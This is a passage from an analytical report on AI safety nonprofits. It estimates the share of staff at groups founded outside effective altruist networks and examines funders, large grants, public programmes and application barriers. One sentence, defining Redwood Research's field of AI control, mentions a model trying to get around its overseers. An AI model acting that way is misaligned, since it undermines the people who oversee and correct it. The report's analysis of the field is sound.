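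Readers also complained that the list had too little academic and Chinese work. The technical table has only one Chinese entry, a research group at Peking University. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But most of the Chinese research groups are at universities, so including them would enlarge the field but add few nonprofits.

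### Removing everything that isn't a nonprofit

The two tables have 114 entries in total. Many are companies, government offices or university groups, which have to be removed to get a count of nonprofits.

| | Technical entries | Technical FTE | Non-technical entries | Non-technical FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 69 | 629 | 45 | 489 |
| Closed by 2025 | −3 | −25 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies | −15 | −163 | −2 | −20 |
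| Government and state-linked bodies | −2 | −51 | −5 | −100 |
| University groups | −17 | −136 | −4 | −53 |
| Left | 32 | 254 | 34 | 316 |

The company staff include the safety teams at Anthropic (40 full-time equivalents) and Google DeepMind (30), and those at Goodfire (29), a startup that studies the inner workings of models. Most of the government staff are at the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. CnAISDA and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance are excluded along with the government bodies because of their links to the Chinese state.

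The university groups range from individual professors' labs to centers such as CHAI and the Stanford Center for AI Safety. The university groups in the non-technical table are Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two Cambridge centers, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

This leaves 66 entries with 570 FTE. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and the Center for AI Safety are in both tables, so there are 64 organizations. The FTE total needs no correction if McAleese divided their staff by type of work, as he seems to have done for Epoch, with 5 in one table and 20 in the other. Some of the smallest technical groups may be companies, but they have only a few FTE each.

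### Sorting the rest by founder

Eight of the 64 organizations are outside-founded or probably so.

| Organization | FTE | Main doubt about the founders |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 20 | No dated record of Joep Meindertsma's activities before 2023 |
| The Future Society | 18 | Nicolas Miailhe's early helpers not fully checked |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 15 | None |
| AI Now Institute | 15 | None |
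| LawZero | 10 | None |
| Encode | 7 | None |
| EleutherAI | 5 | "Not determinable" on the strict test |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | 3 | Stuart Russell's advisory roles |
| Total | 93 | |

Another 12 organizations, with 167 full-time-equivalent staff, are EA-linked. The largest are the Centre for the Governance of AI (40), which began inside Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and METR (31), which grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The others include the Alignment Research Center itself, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Rethink Priorities, SaferAI, CeSIA and Concordia AI.

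The last two are MATS (20) and the London Initiative for Safe AI (10), which Kidd co-founded. He organized an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021, and the list dates MATS to 2021. When the London group opened in 2023, he no longer ran the student group but was already a director of MATS, so he still had a role in the network.

| Founders | Organizations | FTE |
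|---|---|---|
| Outside or probably outside | 8 (13%) | 93 (16%) |
| EA-linked | 12 (19%) | 167 (29%) |
| Unresolved | 44 (69%) | 310 (54%) |

The unresolved group includes the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing, which has too few records to classify, and many organizations whose founders' histories have not been checked. A good number are probably EA-linked. Apollo Research, for example, came out of MATS, and about a tenth of the people who trained at MATS before 2025 have founded AI safety organizations. But training at MATS is a weaker tie than a job at an EA organization, and some trainees had no earlier connection with EA.

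Excluding the unresolved organizations would be a mistake, because the other 20 are far from a random sample of the field. A search for exceptions naturally starts with the organizations most likely to be exceptions, so the outsiders' 36% share of staff among those 20 (93 of 260) is probably too high for the field as a whole.

Outsiders account for 25% of the non-technical staff (78 of 316) but only 6% of the technical staff (15 of 254). This is probably partly because an outsider who wants to do technical research on AI safety can usually do it at a university or a company, and the count excludes both. A campaigner or a policy specialist is more likely to need a new nonprofit. The 6% comes from just two organizations, EleutherAI and LawZero, so one correction could change it a good deal.

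### Which decisions matter most

| Version of the count | Outsiders' FTE | Total FTE | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count above | 93 | 570 | 16% |
| Without the two AI ethics institutes | 63 | 540 | 12% |
| The same, with doubtful cases not counted as outsiders | 35 | 540 | 6% |
| With Americans for Responsible Innovation added as an outsider | 127 | 604 | 21% |
| With outsiders behind a fifth of the unresolved FTE | 155 | 570 | 27% |
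| With university groups, all treated as outsiders | 282 | 759 | 37% |

University groups could change the share more than any other category. The 37% in the last row is an upper limit, because some of these groups have founders with ties to these networks, such as Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. If CHAI and the Stanford center were the only university groups founded outside the networks, the share would stay at 16% (123 of 759). The actual share is probably well above that, since most professors who run a laboratory got there through an ordinary academic career.

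Research papers show a similar pattern. In 2019 a known safety organization or funder was involved in five of the nine AI safety papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. In 2026 the figure was 150 of 954, or 16%, with one of the three conferences still to come. These counts miss some connections to known organizations and funders, and they exclude the reports and blog posts in which safety groups publish much of their work. They still suggest that a lot of technical safety research now happens outside the organizations people usually list, and that the founders of AI safety nonprofits are therefore not representative of the people who do the research.

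The unresolved organizations matter almost as much. The share would stay at 16% if outsiders founded none of them and rise to an implausibly high 71% if outsiders founded all of them. The figure of a fifth is only an illustration, but Apart Research alone, with 30 FTE, would raise the share by about five percentage points if its founders turned out to be outsiders.

Using the wide definition of AI safety raises the outsiders' share only from 12% to 16%, because McAleese included few organizations that work on present harms. The 16% therefore isn't based on a full count of the organizations that fit the wide definition.

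The row with the lowest share keeps PauseAI, EleutherAI and IASEAI in the total but doesn't count them as outsiders. PauseAI matters most of the three because its 20 FTE are the largest figure for any outside-founded group. That figure is also among the least certain, since PauseAI depends mainly on volunteers. The list doesn't show whether the entry includes PauseAI US, whose founder had worked in effective altruism. If half of the 20 FTE belonged to PauseAI US, the outsiders' share in the main count would fall from 16% to 15%.

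A rougher count of the non-technical table might remove only companies and Western government offices, leaving 384 FTE, and treat CnAISDA and both of Zeng Yi's institutes as outside-founded nonprofits. Outsiders would then have 105 FTE, or 27%. Without the two ethics institutes and the two most state-linked Chinese bodies, they would have 60 of 339, or 18%. The more careful count gives similar shares, 25% and 17%, because two changes nearly cancelled out: excluding the Chinese bodies reduced the outsiders' FTE by 27, and excluding the universities reduced the total by 53.

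Counting organizations instead of staff makes little difference on this list, but it could on a more complete one, because groups can have many people but few paid staff. Japan's groups have about a hundred people and only 2.5 paid FTE. If a better search found ten more outside-founded groups with no paid staff, the outsiders' share of organizations would rise from 13% to 24% (18 of 74), while their share of staff would stay the same. The share of staff better reflects how much paid work outsiders' organizations do, but it leaves out the work of volunteer groups, even those that run many courses and talks.

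### What a better count would need

Checking the largest unresolved organizations would be the most useful improvement. Eight of the 44 have 150 of the 310 unresolved FTE: Apart Research (30), Epoch AI (25), Apollo Research (19), Constellation (18), the AI Objectives Institute (16), FAR.AI (15), Transluce (15) and the Center for Long-term AI (12). Resolving all eight would cut the unresolved share of staff from 54% to 28%. The Center for Long-term AI, which is Chinese, would probably take the longest, but a careful checker could finish most of the others in a few days.

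McAleese's tables give each organization's name, founding year, category and headcount, plus a closing date where one applies. A better list would also include each organization's founders, what they did before founding it, its legal form and the share of its staff who work on safety. Even the founding year can be uncertain, since the list gives 2023 for METR, while 金融界 reports that Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start it.

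To find out who funded each organization's start, a researcher could begin with Manifund's *Trace*, a database that combines public records of AI safety grants and has pages for both funders and recipients. The earliest grant to an organization would be a reasonable first guess, but public grant records leave out company memberships and most government contracts.

The search should also use charity registers, the grant lists of foundations outside EA, and local researchers working in Japanese, Chinese, Korean or Portuguese, which would turn up groups that an English-language search misses. Two people should then classify the founders separately and publish their disagreements, so that readers can see how much the result depends on borderline cases such as Russell's.

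## How much money they have

Organizations founded outside effective altruist and rationalist networks have perhaps 16% of the staff at AI safety nonprofits, but donors outside those networks gave only about 2% of what the main AI safety funders distributed in 2025. Those donors' share may reach 15% in 2026, though nearly all of that increase depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

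The total funding of outside-founded groups is harder to calculate because many are small and publish no accounts. Published grants and budgets suggest that most of them have far less money than the groups Coefficient Giving knows best, with LawZero as the main exception.

### Thirteen funders

The sums below come from Manifund's table of AI safety funders, which is the best public one and was last updated on November 1, 2026. The last column shows the result of the usual test for donors.

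| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | EA-linked |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | AI company |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | EA-linked |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | EA-linked |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | EA-linked |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | EA-linked |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | EA-linked |
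| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | EA-linked |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Outside |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | EA-linked |
| Global Technology Risk Foundation | No figure | 10 | Probably outside |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Mixed |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | EA-linked |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit co-founded by Jonas Vollmer, who had earlier helped lead the Effective Altruism Foundation. Lightcone Commons is a grantmaking platform announced in July 2026 by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds closed in August.

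The expected total for 2026 is more than three times the total for 2025. Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54% even though its giving more than doubles, because the other funders' combined giving is growing faster.

EA-linked funders gave about $550 million of the $566 million in 2025, or 97%. For 2026 the figure is $1,564 million of $1,852 million, or 84%. The drop is due to the OpenAI Foundation, without which the EA-linked share in 2026 would be 98%. Schmidt Sciences and Jan Beckers's foundation are too small to change the share much.

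### How solid the totals are

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain large figure in the table. The foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Zaremba, its head of AI resilience, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants and would share them soon. It had not published a list by November 1. Of the programme's four subjects, only the safety of AI models clearly fits the narrow definition of AI safety. The others are defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, and AI's effects on young people.

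If the foundation gave $130 million this year and a quarter of it went to model safety, donors from outside the networks would supply about 4% of the 2026 total, not 15%. The real split could be very different, but until the foundation publishes its grants, nobody outside it can tell whether much changed in 2026.

The table shows zero for the foundation in 2025, although it did give money away that year. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it awarded $40.5 million in December 2025 to 208 community organizations across the United States. Those grants were meant to strengthen local communities and widen access to AI's benefits, so even a broad definition of AI safety would exclude most of them.

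Coefficient Giving's row is more reliable. The organization expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up the field) in 2026, and counts more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. Manifund's $1 billion figure for that year is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. For 2025, Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for the same AI work. Manifund's figure is $409 million, which comes from two grant databases, one of them not limited to AI. Using the lower number would reduce Coefficient Giving's share of the 2025 total from 72% to 69%.

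The databases are also incomplete. As of November 1, Manifund could not find Coefficient's largest AI safety grant or two other large grants in them. Totals based only on the public entries will underestimate how much the biggest recipients get.

Some of the money is counted twice, because Coefficient gives to BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. This overlap has little effect on the totals. Removing the BlueDot, Manifund and Transformative AI Fund rows would lower the 2026 total by $23 million, or about 1%.

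Several funders share donors. Until this year, Jaan Tallinn was the only donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grant rounds. In the 2026 round, he is paying $34.1 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29.0 million. Both men are also funding the first round of Lightcone Commons, so a nonprofit with grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and Coefficient might still depend mostly on Moskovitz.

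The $200 million figure for Longview is partly a guess. It came from a recruitment page that Longview has since removed, and Longview now says only that it expects to direct much more money than it did in 2025. Some of the donors it advises may also have no other connection with EA.

The table also leaves out nearly all the money for work on present harms. If Humanity AI's foundations spent their $500 million pledge at $100 million a year, including that year's spending would raise the outside share for 2026 from 15% to about 19%.

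If the EA-linked share of the money falls over the next few years, AI companies will probably be the main reason. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised $250 million worth of computing over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which the table doesn't include. A nonprofit that tests OpenAI's models might well prefer to depend on Coefficient Giving rather than on money tied to OpenAI. Astralis refuses AI companies' money, so its grantees have at least one source of funding that avoids this conflict of interest.

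### The largest grants

Coefficient Giving's spending rose quickly in 2026. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for catastrophic risks came in 2026.

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, $52 million of it conditional | Not published | Not known |
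| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years | Over $35 million |
| Kairos | $50 million | Two years | $25 million |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | $22.7 million |

Resolution is a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will get $108 million in any case and the other $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power. Coefficient, its only funder so far, confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

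Redwood Research is a laboratory known for its work on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to get around its overseers. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, worked at MIRI before helping to found Redwood, so Redwood is EA-linked. Kairos, which started in mid-2024 and supports student groups interested in AI safety, has doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six.

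Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its donations above $70,000, beginning with $1.96 million from Coefficient in June 2022. Coefficient gave further grants for general support of $6.9 million in 2023, $4.1 million in 2024 and $8.5 million in 2025. The latest entry, $22.7 million in October 2026, is probably the first year's payment of the $68 million renewal, since it is almost exactly a third of that amount. Coefficient gave 96% of the total for donations with a stated amount, which is about $50 million. Epoch also earns money from consulting and from work for AI companies and governments, so Coefficient's share of its total income would be lower.

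This one grant gives Epoch an average of more than seven times EleutherAI's annual budget of under $3 million each year. Resolution's guaranteed $108 million would fund EleutherAI for at least 36 years. Japan's volunteer groups want an extra $2.1 million for 2027, about 1% of what Coefficient committed to Resolution and Redwood together.

These comparisons are an imperfect test of insiders against outsiders. Nobody has documented what ties Irving had when he started Resolution, and Epoch's founders are among the unresolved cases in the staff count. LawZero, founded by an outsider, may receive up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, more than Resolution's grant. The groups also need different amounts of money. Resolution wants to pay well above the usual nonprofit salary and buy a lot of computing power, while a volunteer group may need only one employee and a meeting room.

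Some well-connected groups have a more even mix of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters of FAR.AI's 2025 funding commitments, including Schmidt Sciences and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. It doesn't give the amount from each, so the EA-linked share could be anything from modest to nearly all of the money. FAR.AI planned to use the funding to expand its research staff from 15 to more than 30.

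### Who can get public money

Government programmes could in principle free outside groups from philanthropists, but few of these groups can apply for the money.

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and the fund has since grown to £27 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute checked each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, then invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. After expert reviewers and a board assessed these, it funded 60, or about 7% of all applicants and 59% of those invited.

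The Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per grant, and sometimes more. Its recipients include LawZero and the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford also received funding, and want to make the results of training easier to predict. These academics have little need for contacts in effective altruism, but they have the support of universities, and a group of volunteers with no legal entity would find it hard to compete.

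Companies also pay into the fund, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. Shlegeris of Redwood is one of the fund's advisers.

AI Forge, the American programme, is more restrictive. NSF's *AI Forge* describes its purpose as making AI more reliable, understandable and secure for national security. Only American universities and military academies can apply. Each institution may submit one proposal per round, on one set problem, and the lead researcher must be an American citizen or permanent resident. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing.

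A nonprofit such as EleutherAI could take part in AI Forge only as a university's partner, and only if the programme's administrator approved. A Japanese group would find it harder still. However, 129 institutions have joined, including many that seldom appear on lists of AI safety organizations, such as Sam Houston State University and the University of Central Arkansas. AI Forge may therefore considerably widen the range of people who study AI safety while adding very little to the income of the nonprofits this report covers.

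Governments have made larger commitments to single institutions, above all to LawZero. They were dealing with a Turing Award winner and expected offices and computing centres in their own countries in return. PauseAI can't offer governments either of these. Koskinen writes that in Japan, the government institute's reporting rules make every payment laborious, which discourages it from making small grants.

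### Why outside groups raise less

The funders with the most money are the hardest to apply to.

| How to apply on November 1, 2026 | Funders | Expected giving in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General applications | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Global Technology Risk Foundation, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | $142 million (8%) |
| Calls on particular subjects | Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million (54%) |
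| No open application | OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis, Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences | $710 million (38%) |

Schmidt Sciences ran three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026, all of which had closed by August. Macroscopic reads emails from strangers but doesn't answer most of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round closed in April, and since then applicants have had to apply for its smaller, faster Speculation Grants. About 40 people chosen by the fund can approve these grants, and each has a budget of $400,000 to $500,000.

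A closed application process does more harm to people the funder has never met than to people it knows. A funder that finds grantees through its own research tends to start with people it has heard of, people they recommend, and groups that publish where its staff read. It may never hear of a founder in Tokyo or São Paulo who writes in the local language.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a spring 2026 recruitment post by Coefficient Giving staff, lists three ways their AI grants come about. Some begin with a proposal, which staff have often helped reshape. Others renew support for existing grantees, with an emphasis on greatly expanding the best performers. For the rest, staff decide what the field lacks, look for a strong founder and help that person start quickly. They moved towards this last approach because they weren't getting good applications for many of the gaps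 they saw, and they closed one of their calls for proposals to make time for it.

When a funder headhunts founders, its contacts matter a lot, because somebody has to think of the founder's name. One reader of the post pointed out that the four young grantmakers it mentioned as successful hires had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. These grantmakers look for founders and are not the founders themselves, but people tend to know others from similar places.

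A shortage of staff would also put small groups at a disadvantage, even if the funder had no preference for people it knew. The recruitment post estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year. That would pay for 500 people at $60,000 each, Koskinen's figure for employing a researcher in Japan, but no single grantmaker could investigate 500 people in a year. Renewing one large grant takes far less time.

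Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) also says that Good Ventures, Coefficient's main donor, is not well placed to support some worthwhile areas and organizations. Partly for that reason, it says, the grants Coefficient recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make. Coefficient was trying to attract those donors, so it had a reason to make the opportunities sound good. But if the claim is even roughly right, some deserving groups lack funding for reasons unrelated to their quality.

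### The evidence from Japan

Koskinen's account of Japan is the most detailed description of fundraising as an outsider. He estimates that getting a grant from a Western funder takes 50 to 200 hours of work. People close to him submitted about 20 to 25 applications this year and received only very small grants to hire event venues. He knows about a dozen people who came to Japan, did independent safety research for some months, couldn't get funding and left the field. He thinks the total is two to four times higher.

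He gives five common reasons why people go unfunded, starting with the most frequent. Applications take too long. The chance of success seems too low to justify the effort. Many people know only of Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, and some don't know that foreign funding exists. Some research plans are too vague. Visa, tax or banking rules prevent some people from receiving foreign grants, and Japan has had no local organization that could receive the money for them.

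Most of these reasons would apply equally to a Japanese effective altruist, and none is that funders prefer effective altruists. Some of the groups also have ties to the movement. AI Safety Tokyo works with Effective Altruism Japan, and some of the researchers who gave up had been through MATS or other well-known training programmes. Language, distance and inexperience may explain more of the difficulty in getting funding than whether the founders came from the movement.

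The failure rate is also less striking because most applicants everywhere fail. The Alignment Project funded about 7% of applications. In 2026, a round by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, funded 33 of 581, or just under 6%. If each Japanese application had a similar and independent chance of success, the probability that all 20 to 25 would fail would be between about 14% and 31%, so this could easily happen without any bias against Japan. Applicants to a different mix of funders might have faced better odds, but nobody has published the details.

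Timing probably made things worse. The Long-Term Future Fund used to be the obvious place for an unknown person to ask for a small sum, and it made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024. Its public database lists only 20 grants in 2025 and 13 in 2026, and then the fund closed. Japanese applicants who knew of two funders were applying to one that was winding down and another that was moving towards much larger grants.

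### Whether funders just choose the best work

A funder could reply, with good reason, that it selects for focus and track record, regardless of founders' origins. Many outside-founded groups work on present harms, which Coefficient's AI programme isn't meant to cover, and Coefficient would turn down an effective altruist who proposed the same projects. Redwood and Epoch have produced research that others in the field use. Famous academics also have little trouble getting money. Jacob Tsimerman, for example, received a grant.

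Well-connected groups also have funding gaps. A commenter on the recruitment post named five organizations that could each use another $10 million, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS. Coefficient replied with several possible reasons why groups it rates highly still have gaps. They may want money from other donors, more funding may not meet its standard of cost-effectiveness, it may have funded them recently, or its staff may not have had time to assess them. If groups like METR also have to wait for assessment, the wait is unlikely to be a way of excluding outsiders.

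The problem with this defence is that earlier grants help create the track record. Epoch began with less than $2 million from Coefficient. It used that and later grants to hire people, who produced the work that justified the next grant. Four years later, it receives more than ten times that amount each year. A volunteer group that never gets a first grant may have nothing comparable to show, however able its members are. Funders who select for track record in 2026 therefore partly preserve the choices funders made in 2022, when the field was smaller and its members knew each other better.

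EleutherAI's experience fits neither explanation very well. It had a strong record before it received any EA money, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it a first grant larger than Epoch's first grant, but no increase like Epoch's followed. This may be because EleutherAI releases its models openly, which many safety researchers regard as risky, or because it never asked for more.

### Doors that are open

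BlueDot's grants are also evidence against the view that outsiders are shut out of funding. BlueDot began as a training organization and started making grants on a large scale in 2026. By November 1 it had made 1,181 "rapid" grants, averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants to people changing careers, averaging about $59,000. BlueDot says that applying for a rapid grant takes about 15 minutes and a decision takes five days on average, while applying for a career grant takes about 45 minutes and a decision takes 12 days. Both application times are far below Koskinen's figure of 50 to 200 hours.

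An average BlueDot career grant would cover almost exactly what Koskinen says it costs to employ a researcher in Japan for a year, and 35 of them would fill the whole $2.1 million gap. But the grants go to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and don't give organizations the steady income they need to offer permanent jobs. BlueDot launched them only in May 2026, so they weren't a factor in earlier failures to get money. It also offers seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new projects, with introductions to Coefficient Giving and Longview. This route gets outsiders into the funders' network quickly, but the money they receive is EA-linked.

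People outside a funder's network may not hear about a grant call even when anyone can apply. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to individuals and organizations anywhere in the world. Effective altruism's own website advertised it and listed "increased engagement with EA" among the benefits. People who had never visited the site could still have applied if they had seen the call elsewhere.

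It also doesn't change who makes the decisions. Anyone can apply to Lightcone Commons, which also imports applications from Manifund and hopes to run a round every month. Its fifteen confirmed evaluators include Yudkowsky, Habryka and Nate Soares of MIRI. They may judge unfamiliar proposals fairly, but applicants who share their vocabulary and assumptions have less to explain.

Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for new organizations, could change these nonprofits' funding the most because its grants are so large. It has no deadline and takes expressions of interest from anyone with a plan to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient says it particularly hopes to reach people working at the leading AI companies, who would often come from outside effective altruism but would usually know the field already. The names of its first grantees are not yet public.

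If Coefficient, BlueDot and Lightcone Commons published how many applications they received, where the applicants lived, and how many had an earlier tie to EA or the rationalists, researchers could compare success rates for people with similar plans and experience. That could settle much of the argument, but it would miss founders who never applied, and Koskinen's account suggests there are many of them. Reaching them would take grantmakers who read Japanese, Korean or Portuguese and have time to consider a request for $60,000.
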